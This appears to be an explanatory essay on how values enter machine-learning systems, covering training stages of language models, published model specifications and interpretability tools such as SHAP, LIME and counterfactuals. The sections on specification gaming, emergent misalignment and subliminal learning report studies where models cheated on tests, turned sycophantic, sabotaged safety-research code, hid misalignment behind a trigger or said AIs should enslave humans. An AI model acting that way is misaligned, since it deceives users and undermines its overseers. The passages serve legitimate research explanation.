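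These counts show what authors thought would impress reviewers, which may not be all they cared about. Judging which values a sentence expresses is also partly subjective, and pairs of readers agreed only moderately about the values in each paper. But *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (Jiang, August and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, found a similar emphasis. It used word lists to classify 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022, and those in computer vision stressed performance, generalisability and novelty. Word lists easily miss values that authors express indirectly, so the study is better evidence of which values researchers in a field promote than of which they neglect.

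A field's priorities also affect which architectures engineers can choose from. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2020) examines the rise of deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. The usual story begins with ImageNet, a competition to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. In 2012 a neural network won with an error rate of 16.4%, about ten percentage points below the runner-up, and by 2014 nearly all the entries were neural networks. Yet one team's neural networks had won four other image competitions in the previous 16 months without causing the same excitement. ImageNet was much bigger, with about 1.46 million pictures in its 2010 edition, while an older rival had fewer than 20,000.

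Dotan and Milli argue that ImageNet changed how researchers judged models as well as which model they preferred. Some kinds of model do well with little data, while neural networks tend to overtake them when data and computing power are plentiful. A field that tests models on huge datasets will therefore favour neural networks. Companies then build chips and software for these networks, which improves them further. This way of measuring progress has political effects, because it helps organisations that can afford the computers, encourages mass collection of personal data and uses a great deal of energy.

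Scaling up neural networks has certainly worked, including in logical reasoning, where they were still weak in 2020, and this success could explain why they became dominant. But a field that cared more about energy or privacy could have judged models by their accuracy for a given amount of computing or data, and might have developed different ones. We can conclude less about anyone's motives. A student who trains a neural network today probably does so because the software is free and the results are good, not because she wants large companies to have more power.

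### Cognitive and moral values

Philosophers distinguish cognitive, or epistemic, values from moral and political ones such as fairness. Accuracy is the clearest cognitive value. Simplicity is another, although it is harder to explain why a simpler model should be preferable. Dotan and Milli argue that even these values are not neutral. For example, a biological theory that treats every human as a version of a man is simpler than one with several models of the human body, but it is male-centred. This shows that pursuing a cognitive value can have moral effects, though not that everyone who prefers a simple theory has a moral reason for doing so.

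Many philosophers think a team must use moral values to choose between an accurate but opaque model and an interpretable but less accurate one. In medicine, for example, both a wrong diagnosis and one that no doctor can check can harm a patient. In *Shaking up the dogma*, Grote and Buchholz reply that the team can often choose on cognitive grounds alone. They argue that a real trade-off exists only if the team cannot have both accuracy and interpretability, and neither option is clearly better overall.

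Grote and Buchholz give good examples of both kinds of failure. When the data are a table of meaningful facts, a simple model often predicts as well as a complex one. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, found that three rules using only age and past crimes predicted rearrest as accurately as COMPAS. In other cases, one aim clearly matters more. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, produces hypotheses that biologists can test by experiment. Biologists therefore have good reason to want the most accurate predictions, even if they cannot follow how the program makes them. Grote and Buchholz also point out that nobody has proved that accuracy and interpretability must conflict, whereas mathematicians have proved that some fairness measures conflict with each other.

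The Catalan prison study provides a test of the claim about simple models. Singh and Castillo compared their basic scoring model with a complex one that an outside audit had recommended. They used balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on people who reoffended and on people who did not. The models scored almost the same, 70.0% for the simple one and 70.7% for the complex one, but their errors differed. The simple model missed 17% of reoffenders, compared with 12% for the complex model, and wrongly flagged 43% of people who did not reoffend, compared with 47%. Someone who thinks missing a reoffender is much worse than a false alarm would therefore prefer the complex model. Moving the cut-offs might bring the error rates closer together, but choosing a cut-off requires the same judgement about which errors are worse. A team that settles on a simple model still has to choose among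 many simple models that treat individuals differently.

The AlphaFold example works because AlphaFold's purpose is already clear, which Grote and Buchholz make a condition of their argument. In a hospital, the purpose may be in dispute. A program that picks out scans for a specialist to review has less need to be interpretable than one that helps a doctor justify an operation, and deciding which to build is partly a moral question. Grote and Buchholz also discuss a network for reading mammograms that shows doctors which parts of the image it compared with typical examples. It is nearly as accurate as the best opaque networks. If a gap remains, a hospital that chose it would accept a few more mistakes to be able to check the reasoning.

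Grote and Buchholz do not claim that machine-learning models are value-neutral, and they allow that some trade-offs may have no purely cognitive solution. They are right that choosing between accuracy and interpretability does not always require a moral judgement. But in many of their cases, someone has already made a moral judgement by deciding what the model is for and which mistakes matter most.

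### Inferring a value from an architecture

An outsider can infer very little about a company's values from its use of a large neural network. Its engineers may have weighed interpretability against accuracy, or they may have used what everyone else uses. The choice is more revealing if a simple model would have worked as well, because performance then doesn't explain why the company chose an opaque one. But the reason could be secrecy or just habit, and an outsider can't tell which from the architecture. Miller's principle for reading values from objects requires that a feature have no other reasonable justification, but most architectures have several.

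The effects are no easier to infer. Nobody could tell from the code that divides the census records how fair the resulting models would be. Researchers found out by building many versions and comparing them. The designers of an ordinary product usually have only one version, so they may not know what effects such choices had.

Automating a design choice can leave even fewer reasons behind it to ask about. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti, 2026) describes how psychiatrists help select the inputs for a model of brain scans, such as the thickness of the cortex, and can explain each choice by the standards of their field. When a network constructs its own inputs from the raw images, it is hard to tell whether they reflect anything a psychiatrist would consider relevant.

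Sometimes, however, designers build a value into a model's structure in a form that others can read. Singh and Castillo coded every fact about a prisoner so that a higher number meant a higher risk, and allowed no negative weights. Progress in rehabilitation can therefore never raise a prisoner's risk score. An outsider with access to the model could see this constraint and make a good guess at its purpose, because the designers chose a structure that guarantees the effect they wanted.

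## How training gives language models values, planned and unplanned

Singh and Castillo could build in their constraint because each weight in their model has an obvious meaning. A large language model has billions of parameters without obvious meanings, and nobody knows how to set them by hand to make the model honest. So developers train the model in stages and hope each stage brings its behaviour closer to what they want.

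Developers begin by training the model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text. The method is the same as for a hiring model, with the next token as the recorded outcome. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not reliably answer questions. The rest of the process, which turns the base model into an assistant, is called post-training. Developers usually start by training the model on questions paired with good answers, so that it learns to produce similar ones. In preference training, which comes next, people or other language models pick the better of two answers to the same question. Murray-Rust and colleagues mention raters in Kenya who did this for a dollar an hour.

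The developer can use these comparisons to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score, r. Training adjusts the scores until this formula fits the raters' choices as well as possible:

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The probability is 0.5 if the two scores are equal and 0.88 if A's score is 2 points higher. The developer then trains the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Some developers also guide the training with a specification, a document that describes how the model should behave.

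A value in the finished assistant could come from any of these stages. To find out which, researchers have to test the model between stages.

### Example answers and preference data

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, ran such tests on small open models from two families, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3. They started with 8,100 prompts that people from 75 countries had written for an earlier dataset, removed the purely factual ones, and took 50 questions on each of 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. At regular points in training, each model answered each of the 550 questions five times. Another language model, GPT-4o, estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral about the topic. The average of these probabilities over all the questions on a topic was called the model's value on that topic. Two of the researchers checked 100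 of GPT-4o's classifications and agreed with 92%.

This is a narrow measure of a value because it covers only what a model writes when asked for its opinion. A model that writes neutral answers about immigration might still treat immigrants badly when it sorts job applications. But the measure is easy to repeat hundreds of times, so the researchers could see when a stance appeared.

Most stances appeared early, while the models were learning from example answers. The examples came from one of two popular datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and Alpaca contains tasks and answers written by a language model. With WildChat, the smaller Llama's probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 and nearly peaked within the first 9% of training. With Alpaca, neutrality rose by only 0.01, while support rose by 0.15. The models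 were picking up the stances in the examples, where about 72% of the relevant WildChat answers were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca answers were supportive.

The makers of both datasets wanted to teach models to follow instructions, not to hold opinions. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that WildChat is neutral because GPT-3.5 tended to avoid taking sides. A developer who chose WildChat for its realistic questions would therefore also have copied another company's reluctance to give political opinions, perhaps without noticing.

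Preference training with two widely used datasets usually changed these stances much less. In one exception, support on climate change rose by 0.27, more than Alpaca's effect on immigration. The researchers thought the preference data might explain the small changes, so they measured the stances of the preferred and rejected answers. In most pairs, the two answers took nearly the same stance and differed in length, tone or style. Choosing the clearer of two neutral answers does not train the model to be less neutral.

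To test this explanation, researchers had a language model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They then trained models on these pairs, always marking the supportive answer as preferred. With the same data and starting model, the smaller Llama's probability of giving a supportive answer on immigration rose by 0.53 with one common training algorithm, by 0.15 with another and not at all with a third.

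The differences come from how each algorithm limits change. The one with no effect, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), uses a separate reward model and looks for parameters that maximise

average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

A large β keeps the model close to what it learned from the example answers, and its stances moved more when the researchers lowered β. DPO (direct preference optimisation) had the largest effect. It uses no separate reward model and makes the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less probable, relative to the starting model. DPO strengthened a stance that the model already leaned towards, but when the researchers reversed the labels, it moved the model only part of the way towards opposition. The third algorithm, SIMPO, changes the model little further once the preferred answer leads by a fixed margin.

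An engineer might choose one of these algorithms because it is cheaper or more stable. As with the division of the census records, nobody would guess from that reason how much the choice affects the model's opinions.

The largest models in these experiments had 8 billion parameters, and companies may use private preference data whose paired responses differ more in values. Some evidence suggests that the pattern extends to bigger systems. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, a 2026 post by Engels, Conmy and colleagues that Bhatia and colleagues cite, reports a similar pattern for safety in Google's Gemini.

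### What the base model contributes

*Value Drifts* leaves open how much of a model's values come from pretraining, the first stage of training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) looks for traces of that stage in reward models. Developers build a reward model by training an existing language model on preference judgements, so its values may come from pretraining as well as from those judgements.

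The researchers used exhaustive token search, in which a reward model scores every token in its vocabulary as an answer to a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This ranks all the possible one-token answers, so the result does not depend on which answers a chatbot happens to produce. In an earlier study, some of the same researchers compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The one built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, and the one built on Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest.

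In the new study, researchers asked ten leading reward models, all built on Gemma or Llama, 54 versions of the question, half about the greatest thing and half about the worst. They grouped the answers using psychologists' lists of words about agency (individual goals, such as success and skills) and communion (relationships, such as love and friends). When the question was about the greatest thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing, so the models were responding to the question rather than just giving certain words high scores regardless of what was asked.

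The difference is one of degree. On average, the ten best answers from a Gemma-based model included five communion words and no agency words, while those from a Llama-based model included 3.67 and 2.33. The researchers also found differences on a list of moral words, but these are harder to interpret because the same model family ranked words about authority, loyalty and sanctity higher whether the question was about the greatest thing or the worst.

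Christian and colleagues traced the split between agency and communion back to the base models. They found it in the probabilities that small versions of Llama and Gemma gave to the words, both before and after post-training. They also compared pairs of post-trained models over their whole shared vocabulary. If p is the probability that Gemma gives to a token and q is the probability that Llama gives to it, the token's score is

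½(p + q) × (ln q − ln p)

The second factor compares the two models, but it can be large even for tokens that both models almost never use. If q is one in a million and p is one in a billion, the second factor is 6.9, but the first factor makes the score almost zero. A token with p = 0.2 and q = 0.6 scores 0.44. Of about 85,500 tokens, "Freedom" had the highest score, which makes it the most characteristic of Llama, and "Love" had the lowest apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models of different sizes, and the gap mostly grew as the models got bigger.

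More preference data reduced the gap but did not reliably remove it. The researchers trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed for about the first third of training and then persisted. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Even after 100,000, models built on Qwen still differed from both Llama and Gemma models. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still had a striking gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, possibly because its method is designed to preserve more of the original language model.

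A ranking of single words is limited evidence about the advice a chatbot gives. Christian and colleagues point out that the earlier study found similar patterns in answers of up to nine tokens, but those answers are still short. The safest conclusion is that reward models trained on the same preference data can differ systematically depending on their base model.

Suppose a start-up builds an assistant that advises people on job offers, and chooses Llama over Gemma for its licence and benchmark scores. If the difference between the two models carries over to the assistant, users may read slightly more about independence and slightly less about living near their families than they would have with Gemma. The choice is then value-laden, but few teams are likely to record it that way, and the start-up's records would describe a decision about licences and performance.

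The two studies measured different things, which may explain why they seem to disagree about which training stage matters most. Example answers often take a position on political questions, so training on them can easily replace the base model's stance. They probably contain much less about whether love is better than freedom, so the base model's tendency on that question may remain.

### Published specifications

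Some companies now publicly state which values they want their models to have. According to *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026), leading developers around the world have begun to publish specifications for their models. Two prominent ones are Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec.

Mor, Abend and colleagues, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, describe the constitution of January 2026 as an 84-page document written primarily for Claude. Its main writers, Askell and Carlsmith, say that Anthropic wants its models to be broadly safe (not undermining appropriate human oversight of AI), broadly ethical, compliant with the company's more specific guidelines, and genuinely helpful. *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) mostly explains what Claude should weigh and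 why, and gives few fixed rules. Anthropic wants Claude to understand its situation well enough to work out the rules for itself.

OpenAI writes the Model Spec mainly for people, according to its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). The Spec's core is a "chain of command" that ranks instructions from OpenAI, businesses that build on its models, and users. No instruction can override the hard rule against helping a user make a bomb, but the rule against abuse is only a default, so the model will usually insult a user who asks for it in fun.

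In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* justifies the change on the grounds that more capable models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes one of the more specific pieces of guidance, which is that users can ask the model to take a particular perspective, but it should not adopt one merely because it infers that they would like to hear it.

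These documents are much better evidence of intended values than anything Kistler and Bhaumik could find about Eightfold's score. Outsiders can also compare versions. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) did so in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and noticed that OpenAI had removed or cut back passages that encouraged the model to love humanity and be curious. OpenAI said it was retiring style guidance, but Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity is not a matter of style. Outsiders cannot check some other statements by reading the document. For example, OpenAI says it intends to optimise answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue, but an outsider would need to see the training objective to know whether it does.

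Mowshowitz also points out that the five values often conflict. Suppose an employer asks a model to write rejection letters that do not mention that software scored the applicants. Faithfulness to the employer's intent favours leaving this out, while transparency and the applicants' agency favour including it. Nobody could predict what the model would do from the list of values alone. The chain of command settles many conflicts between instructions, and OpenAI adds examples of how to apply the principles. But Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they do not show what the model should do in hard cases. Anthropic deliberately leaves many conflicts to Claude's judgement, which makes the constitution a weaker guide to what Claude will do in any one of them.

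Neither company claims that its models always behave as it wants. In *Claude's New Constitution* (2026), Anthropic says that the document directly shapes Claude's behaviour but that Claude may not always live up to it. OpenAI gives four reasons for such gaps:

- The company may update the document before it retrains the model.
- Training can accidentally teach behaviour that contradicts the document.
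- Training cannot cover every situation that arises in use.
- A model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, and then behave differently somewhere new.

Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *SpecEval*, measured gaps between companies' specifications and their models' behavior. They broke the specifications of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google into 118 statements and had a language model write 20 test prompts for each. They collected answers from 16 models and had language models judge whether each answer complied. For the main result, each company's model judged its own answers against that company's specification. Anthropic's model judged itself compliant on 82% of the prompts, OpenAI's on 76% and Google's on 64%.

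The researchers chose prompts that would produce a mixture of good and bad answers, so these figures do not mean that Claude broke its rules in almost a fifth of ordinary conversations. Google's "specification" was a set of rules from 2022 for Sparrow, an earlier research chatbot, so Google's low score is weak evidence of whether its models did what Google wanted at the time of the test. The companies have since replaced all the models in the main comparison, and Anthropic has replaced the constitution.

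Some low scores resulted from how the rules were worded. OpenAI's document at the time said that in dangerous situations a model should admit its lack of expertise and offer only generic advice. Several models explained how to perform CPR, and the judges marked them down for it, although CPR could have saved the person's life. These answers served the rule's purpose even though they broke the rule as written. A reader who saw only the scores would have concluded that the models put too little weight on preventing harm.

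OpenAI has since published its own tests, which use a small number of examples to cover as much of the Model Spec as possible. It reports that its newer models comply with it better, though a small part of the improvement comes from judging older models by newer rules.

### Gaming the objective

Training can also produce values that nobody specified. One way this happens is specification gaming, in which a system satisfies its formal objective in a way its designers did not want. One program learned to exploit bugs in a computer game to crash it just before losing. Another, trained to recognise skin cancer, relied on the presence of a ruler, which doctors had more often placed next to malignant growths when photographing them.

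Failures like these are easy to recognise once found, but it is harder to notice when a system settles on one plausible interpretation of its designers' aims and neglects another. For example, an assistant that learns from people's approval may learn to please them when its designers wanted it to help them. Ahmed and colleagues note that an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 made it more sycophantic, contrary to OpenAI's specification. OpenAI blamed how it had weighted different feedback signals.

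Designers' reasons will not reveal specification gaming, because it arises from possibilities they overlooked. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues argued in *Specification gaming* (2020) that foreseeing every loophole gets harder as tasks become more complex. Testing the system's effects is more promising, but testers still have to recognise that something is wrong, and they may mistake flattery for good service.

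### Emergent misalignment

Specification gaming concerns the task that designers set, but training can also affect behaviour outside that task. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found that training on one narrow task could change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the answer contains a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the model ordinary questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight questions that the researchers selected, it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, such as saying that AIs should enslave humans or giving dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o never did so. On a broader set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 6% of the time.

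Two variations help explain the result. In one, the answers contained the same insecure code, but the users asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The model showed no broad misalignment. The misalignment apparently depended on the deception in the original examples, and someone who inspected only the code could not have told the two datasets apart. In the other variation, the training examples contained insecure code only when the request included a particular trigger. The model gave misaligned answers when the trigger was present and seemed normal otherwise, so a tester who did not know the trigger would have missed the problem.

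Other researchers have reproduced the effect many times. Turner, Soligo and colleagues, in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless tips on extreme sports. They got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and found the effect in models with as few as half a billion parameters. In the 2026 *Nature* version of the original study, rates reached about 50% with a more recent model. The misalignment can be easy to undo. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, reports that training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour. It also identifies internal features linked to the misalignment.

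In all these experiments, the researchers chose data that was plainly bad. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied a case closer to an accident that could happen at a company. They gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's own training where such cheating worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved elsewhere. In one test, it tried to sabotage code for safety research 12% of the time. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated but mostly behaved well otherwise. As with the security class, the effect of training on an action depended on whether the action appeared to be permitted.

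These emergent values are tendencies rather than a fixed character. Even on the selected questions, Betley and colleagues' model gave acceptable or confused answers most of the time.

### Subliminal learning

Reading the training data and removing anything harmful may not prevent a model from learning unplanned values. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a model, the "teacher", that it loved owls and had it write thousands of lists of numbers. They removed every answer that contained anything except numbers in the right format, and trained a second copy of the original model, the "student", on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose owls more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training.

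The same thing happened with a harmful tendency. The researchers used a teacher that had become misaligned after being trained on insecure code, and they removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student still gave misaligned answers almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of normal teachers.

The effect generally required teacher and student to share the same base model. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why. In outline, suppose the two models start with identical parameters and training then changes the teacher's by a small amount Δ. On any given input, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J is a table of how much each output changes with each parameter. If the student takes a small step towards matching the teacher's output, its parameters move in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step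 and the teacher's change is

Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

The overlap is never negative, so training the student to match the teacher on any inputs, even lists of numbers, tends to move it towards whatever else the teacher has learned. If the models start with different parameters, Δ doesn't have the same meaning in the student, and the argument fails.

Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025), reproduced subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher model's preferences from data that seems unrelated to them, and found the effect fragile. It depended on a few tokens where teachers with different preferences would have written different things. Leaving those tokens out of the training mostly removed the effect, and rewording the prompts was usually enough to suppress it. Accidental transmission may therefore be less common than the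 original experiment suggests. But a reviewer looking for harmful content would not find these tokens, so data that passes review can still shift a model's values.

WildChat spread neutrality through answers in which GPT-3.5 visibly avoided taking sides, so a reviewer who measured the answers' stances would have found it. That check would miss a trait passed on by subliminal learning, because the trait isn't visible in the training data.

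### What a design record can still support

Suppose an investigator had a company's whole design record: the specification, the example answers, the preference data, the training algorithm and the name of the base model. She could predict some of the assistant's stances by measuring the stances in the example answers. The company's reasons for choosing those examples would help her much less, because a team may choose a dataset for its realistic questions and unintentionally train the model on its political views too.

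An analyst could predict less about an assistant's values if the company left out the base model or the algorithm. Two teams could use the same specification and preference data and still produce assistants with different values, so those two documents are not enough to identify the finished assistant's values. The analyst would also need to know which model generated any artificial training data, and what that model was like. Even a list of numbers could affect the assistant's values if the model that generated it shared the assistant's base model.

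A clean record does not rule out harmful tendencies in the assistant. Turner and colleagues report that experts surveyed before Betley and colleagues published their result found it highly unexpected. Those experts had no reason to predict that training a model on insecure code would lead it to express contempt for humans. The next surprise may come from data that looks just as unrelated to the harm it causes.

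After a test reveals a tendency, a researcher can check each possible cause in the record by training another model with a single change. Betley and colleagues did this when they kept the insecure code but changed the reason for the request. Retraining a large commercial model this way would be very expensive, and few outsiders have the data. They can experiment on small models, but the results may not apply exactly to larger ones. For instance, the gap between "Love" and "Freedom" mostly grew with model size.

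## What feature scores, counterfactuals and simple models reveal

Several popular interpretability tools work by sending a model inputs and studying its predictions. An investigator can use them without retraining the model or looking at its internal activations. These tools suit models with a manageable list of inputs, such as a patient's diagnoses and past costs.

### Dividing a prediction among the inputs

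A feature attribution method starts from the difference between one prediction and some reference point, such as the average prediction, and divides it among the inputs. One popular way of dividing it uses Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapted them into a method called SHAP. In outline, it works like this:

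1. Start from the average prediction, as if nothing were known about the patient.
2. Reveal the patient's inputs one at a time, and record how much each one changes the expected prediction.
3. Do this for every possible order of the inputs, and average the changes that each input makes.

As a formula, the score of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and v(S) is the expected prediction when only the inputs in the set S are known. The sum covers every set S that leaves out i. The fraction in the first bracket is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i.

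Lundberg and Lee showed that, once v is fixed, only these scores satisfy three requirements. The scores must add up to the prediction, a missing input must score zero, and an input's score must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes more.

An invented example shows what the scores look like. A hospital uses this model:

predicted cost = 0.5 × last year's spending + 500 × number of chronic conditions

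The average patient spent $6,000 last year and has three chronic conditions, so the average prediction is $4,500. Ana and Ben each have five conditions, but Ana spent $10,000 and Ben spent $4,000.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | $4,500 | $4,500 |
| Score for spending | +$2,000 | −$1,000 |
| Score for chronic conditions | +$1,000 | +$1,000 |
| Predicted cost | $7,500 | $4,500 |

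The scores are easy to calculate because the model only adds its weighted inputs together. If the inputs are independent, each one's score is its weight times the difference between the patient's value and the average. For example, Ana's score for spending is 0.5 × (10,000 − 6,000).

The order in which we change the inputs matters when they interact. Suppose the model added another $600 for anyone above average on both inputs. If we start from an average patient and change one input at a time to match Ana, the $600 appears only with the second change, so the input changed second gets all of it. Averaging over the two orders gives each input $300, so Ana's scores become $2,300 and $1,300.

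Calculating the scores exactly soon becomes impractical. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) explains that the method has to consider every combination of inputs, and that the number of combinations doubles with each added input. Twenty inputs have more than a million combinations, and Eightfold's software uses hundreds of inputs. Programs therefore usually estimate the scores from a sample.

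### Exact scores for the wrong target

Suppose the hospital offers extra nursing to everyone with a predicted cost of at least $6,000. Ana gets it and Ben does not, although they have the same number of conditions. The scores correctly show that the different outcomes are due to spending, but not whether low spending should count against Ben.

How useful Ben's low spending is as evidence depends on what the hospital wants the prediction for. If it is planning next year's budget, his low spending is useful evidence that he will cost little again. If it wants to find the patients with the greatest need, his low spending may only mean that he had trouble getting to a doctor. This was the problem with the hospital software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. Ben's feature scores would be the same, and equally exact, in both cases.

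Even a model trained to predict illness could rely heavily on spending, since people who use a lot of care are often ill. Obermeyer and colleagues gave the same inputs to models with three different targets. A list of important inputs is therefore weak evidence of what a model predicts, and no evidence of whether that was the right thing to predict. Judging whether the target was right requires a separate measure of need.

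The same limit applies to the training objective. If the hospital had penalised underestimates more heavily than overestimates, training might have produced larger weights, and the scores would have divided up the larger predictions just as exactly. A reader could not have told from the scores that someone had weighed one error against the other.

Attribution is more useful when the model relies on an input it plainly should not use. If $1,000 of Ben's prediction had come from his postal code, he or a regulator could have questioned the use of that input.

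### Fitting a simple model around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced another method for finding such inputs. It is called LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". LIME builds a simple model, known as a surrogate, that imitates the complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single case. To explain why a program classified a message as it did, LIME makes many copies of the message with random words deleted and runs the program on each copy. It then looks for a short list of weighted words that reproduces the program's answers as closely as possible. The surrogate g minimises

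Σ π(z) × ( f(z) − g(z) )²

where f(z) is the original model's answer for the altered copy z, and π(z) is a weight that is larger for copies closer to the original message. For photographs, LIME greys out patches instead of deleting words.

One of the first tests of LIME used a program that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the program relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. On a new collection of web pages about religion, the program was right only 57% of the time. People with no training in machine learning then used LIME's explanations to mark words for removal. After three rounds, which took about 11 minutes, the retrained programs did much better on the new pages.

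In another test, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing any explanations, 12 students mentioned snow or the background as something the classifier might be using, and ten trusted it. After LIME highlighted the relevant patches, 25 mentioned the background and only three still trusted the classifier.

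These successes concern the kind of accidental rule that no design record would contain. But the students could recognise the mistake because they already knew that snow does not make an animal a wolf. Spending is a sensible input for predicting cost, so they would have found nothing to object to in a similar test with Ana and Ben. A linear surrogate fitted to the hospital's model would just return the weights 0.5 and 500.

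LIME can also miss a rule that can't be expressed in terms of the parts it divides an input into. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro". The sepia tone covers the whole picture, so no set of patches can explain the label. A surrogate may also fit badly if the original model is highly non-linear even among very similar cases, though the investigator can measure how closely the two agree.

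### "You would have been accepted if ..."

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have produced a different result. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a person who was refused a loan because their income was £30,000 and would have got it if their income had been £45,000. They argue that such explanations can help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better result next time, without needing to understand how the model works internally.

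To find a counterfactual, a program searches for an altered set of inputs x′ that makes this sum small:

λ × ( f(x′) − y′ )² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's real inputs, y′ is the desired prediction, and d is the distance between the real and altered inputs. The program raises λ until the prediction is close enough to y′.

Ben needs a predicted cost of $6,000 to get into the program. He would reach it if he had spent $7,000 instead of $4,000, or if he had eight chronic conditions instead of five. The spending counterfactual comes closer than his Shapley scores to exposing what is wrong. It shows that a program for sick people would have accepted him if he had spent more without being any sicker, and many readers would want to know why. But the same counterfactual would be unremarkable in a budgeting tool, so it looks odd only to a reader who knows the program is for sick people and doubts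 that spending measures how sick someone is.

The program also has to compare the size of a $3,000 change in spending with that of a change of three illnesses. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by how much that input typically varies among the people in the data. If spending typically varies by $3,000 and the number of illnesses by one, the spending change has a size of 1 and the illness change a size of 3, so the program would give Ben the spending explanation. In a hospital where the typical variations are $1,000 and two illnesses, the sizes are 3 and 1.5, and the program would give him the illness explanation, even if both hospitals used the same prediction model.

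Wachter and colleagues showed how much the measure of distance affects counterfactuals, using a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam scores and race. They chose data known to produce bias against Black students, and looked for the smallest changes to each student's inputs that would have given an average prediction. With a plain measure of distance, the method raised one student's grade average from 2.7 to an impossible 8.4. After they rescaled the inputs, it left that student's grades alone and raised the exam score instead.

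In Wachter and colleagues' examples, the counterfactuals for the two Black students raised their exam scores and changed their race to white. This was evidence that the network treated them differently because of their race. The white students' counterfactuals came from the same network but did not mention race. The researchers therefore warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant. They expect large statistical comparisons to uncover systematic bias better than individual explanations do.

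### Deciding which changes are possible

Designers often restrict counterfactuals to changes that people can make, since a rejected applicant can't act on advice to change race. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) point out in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that a search for the easiest changes may hide the fact that a decision depended largely on race, and leave people believing that the result was under their control. An explanation designed to help someone get a loan next time may therefore be a poor way to discover discrimination.

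Deciding what is feasible also requires knowledge outside the model. Suppose a lender uses income and length of employment, and tells an applicant to earn $5,000 more. She could find a better-paid job, but that would reset her length of employment and might lead to another rejection. If she waits for a raise, both inputs improve, and she may need less than the extra $5,000. Someone caring for a sick relative may be unable to do either. Barocas and colleagues note that a lender could tailor its advice by collecting more information about people's health and families, but that this would invade their privacy.

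The advice can also fail for mathematical reasons. A model might raise the scores of people who have been in a job for two to four years and lower the scores of those who have stayed for five or more. An applicant told only that a longer stay would help could wait too long. The lender may also retrain the model before she reapplies, so Wachter and colleagues have suggested treating a counterfactual as a promise that the lender must keep.

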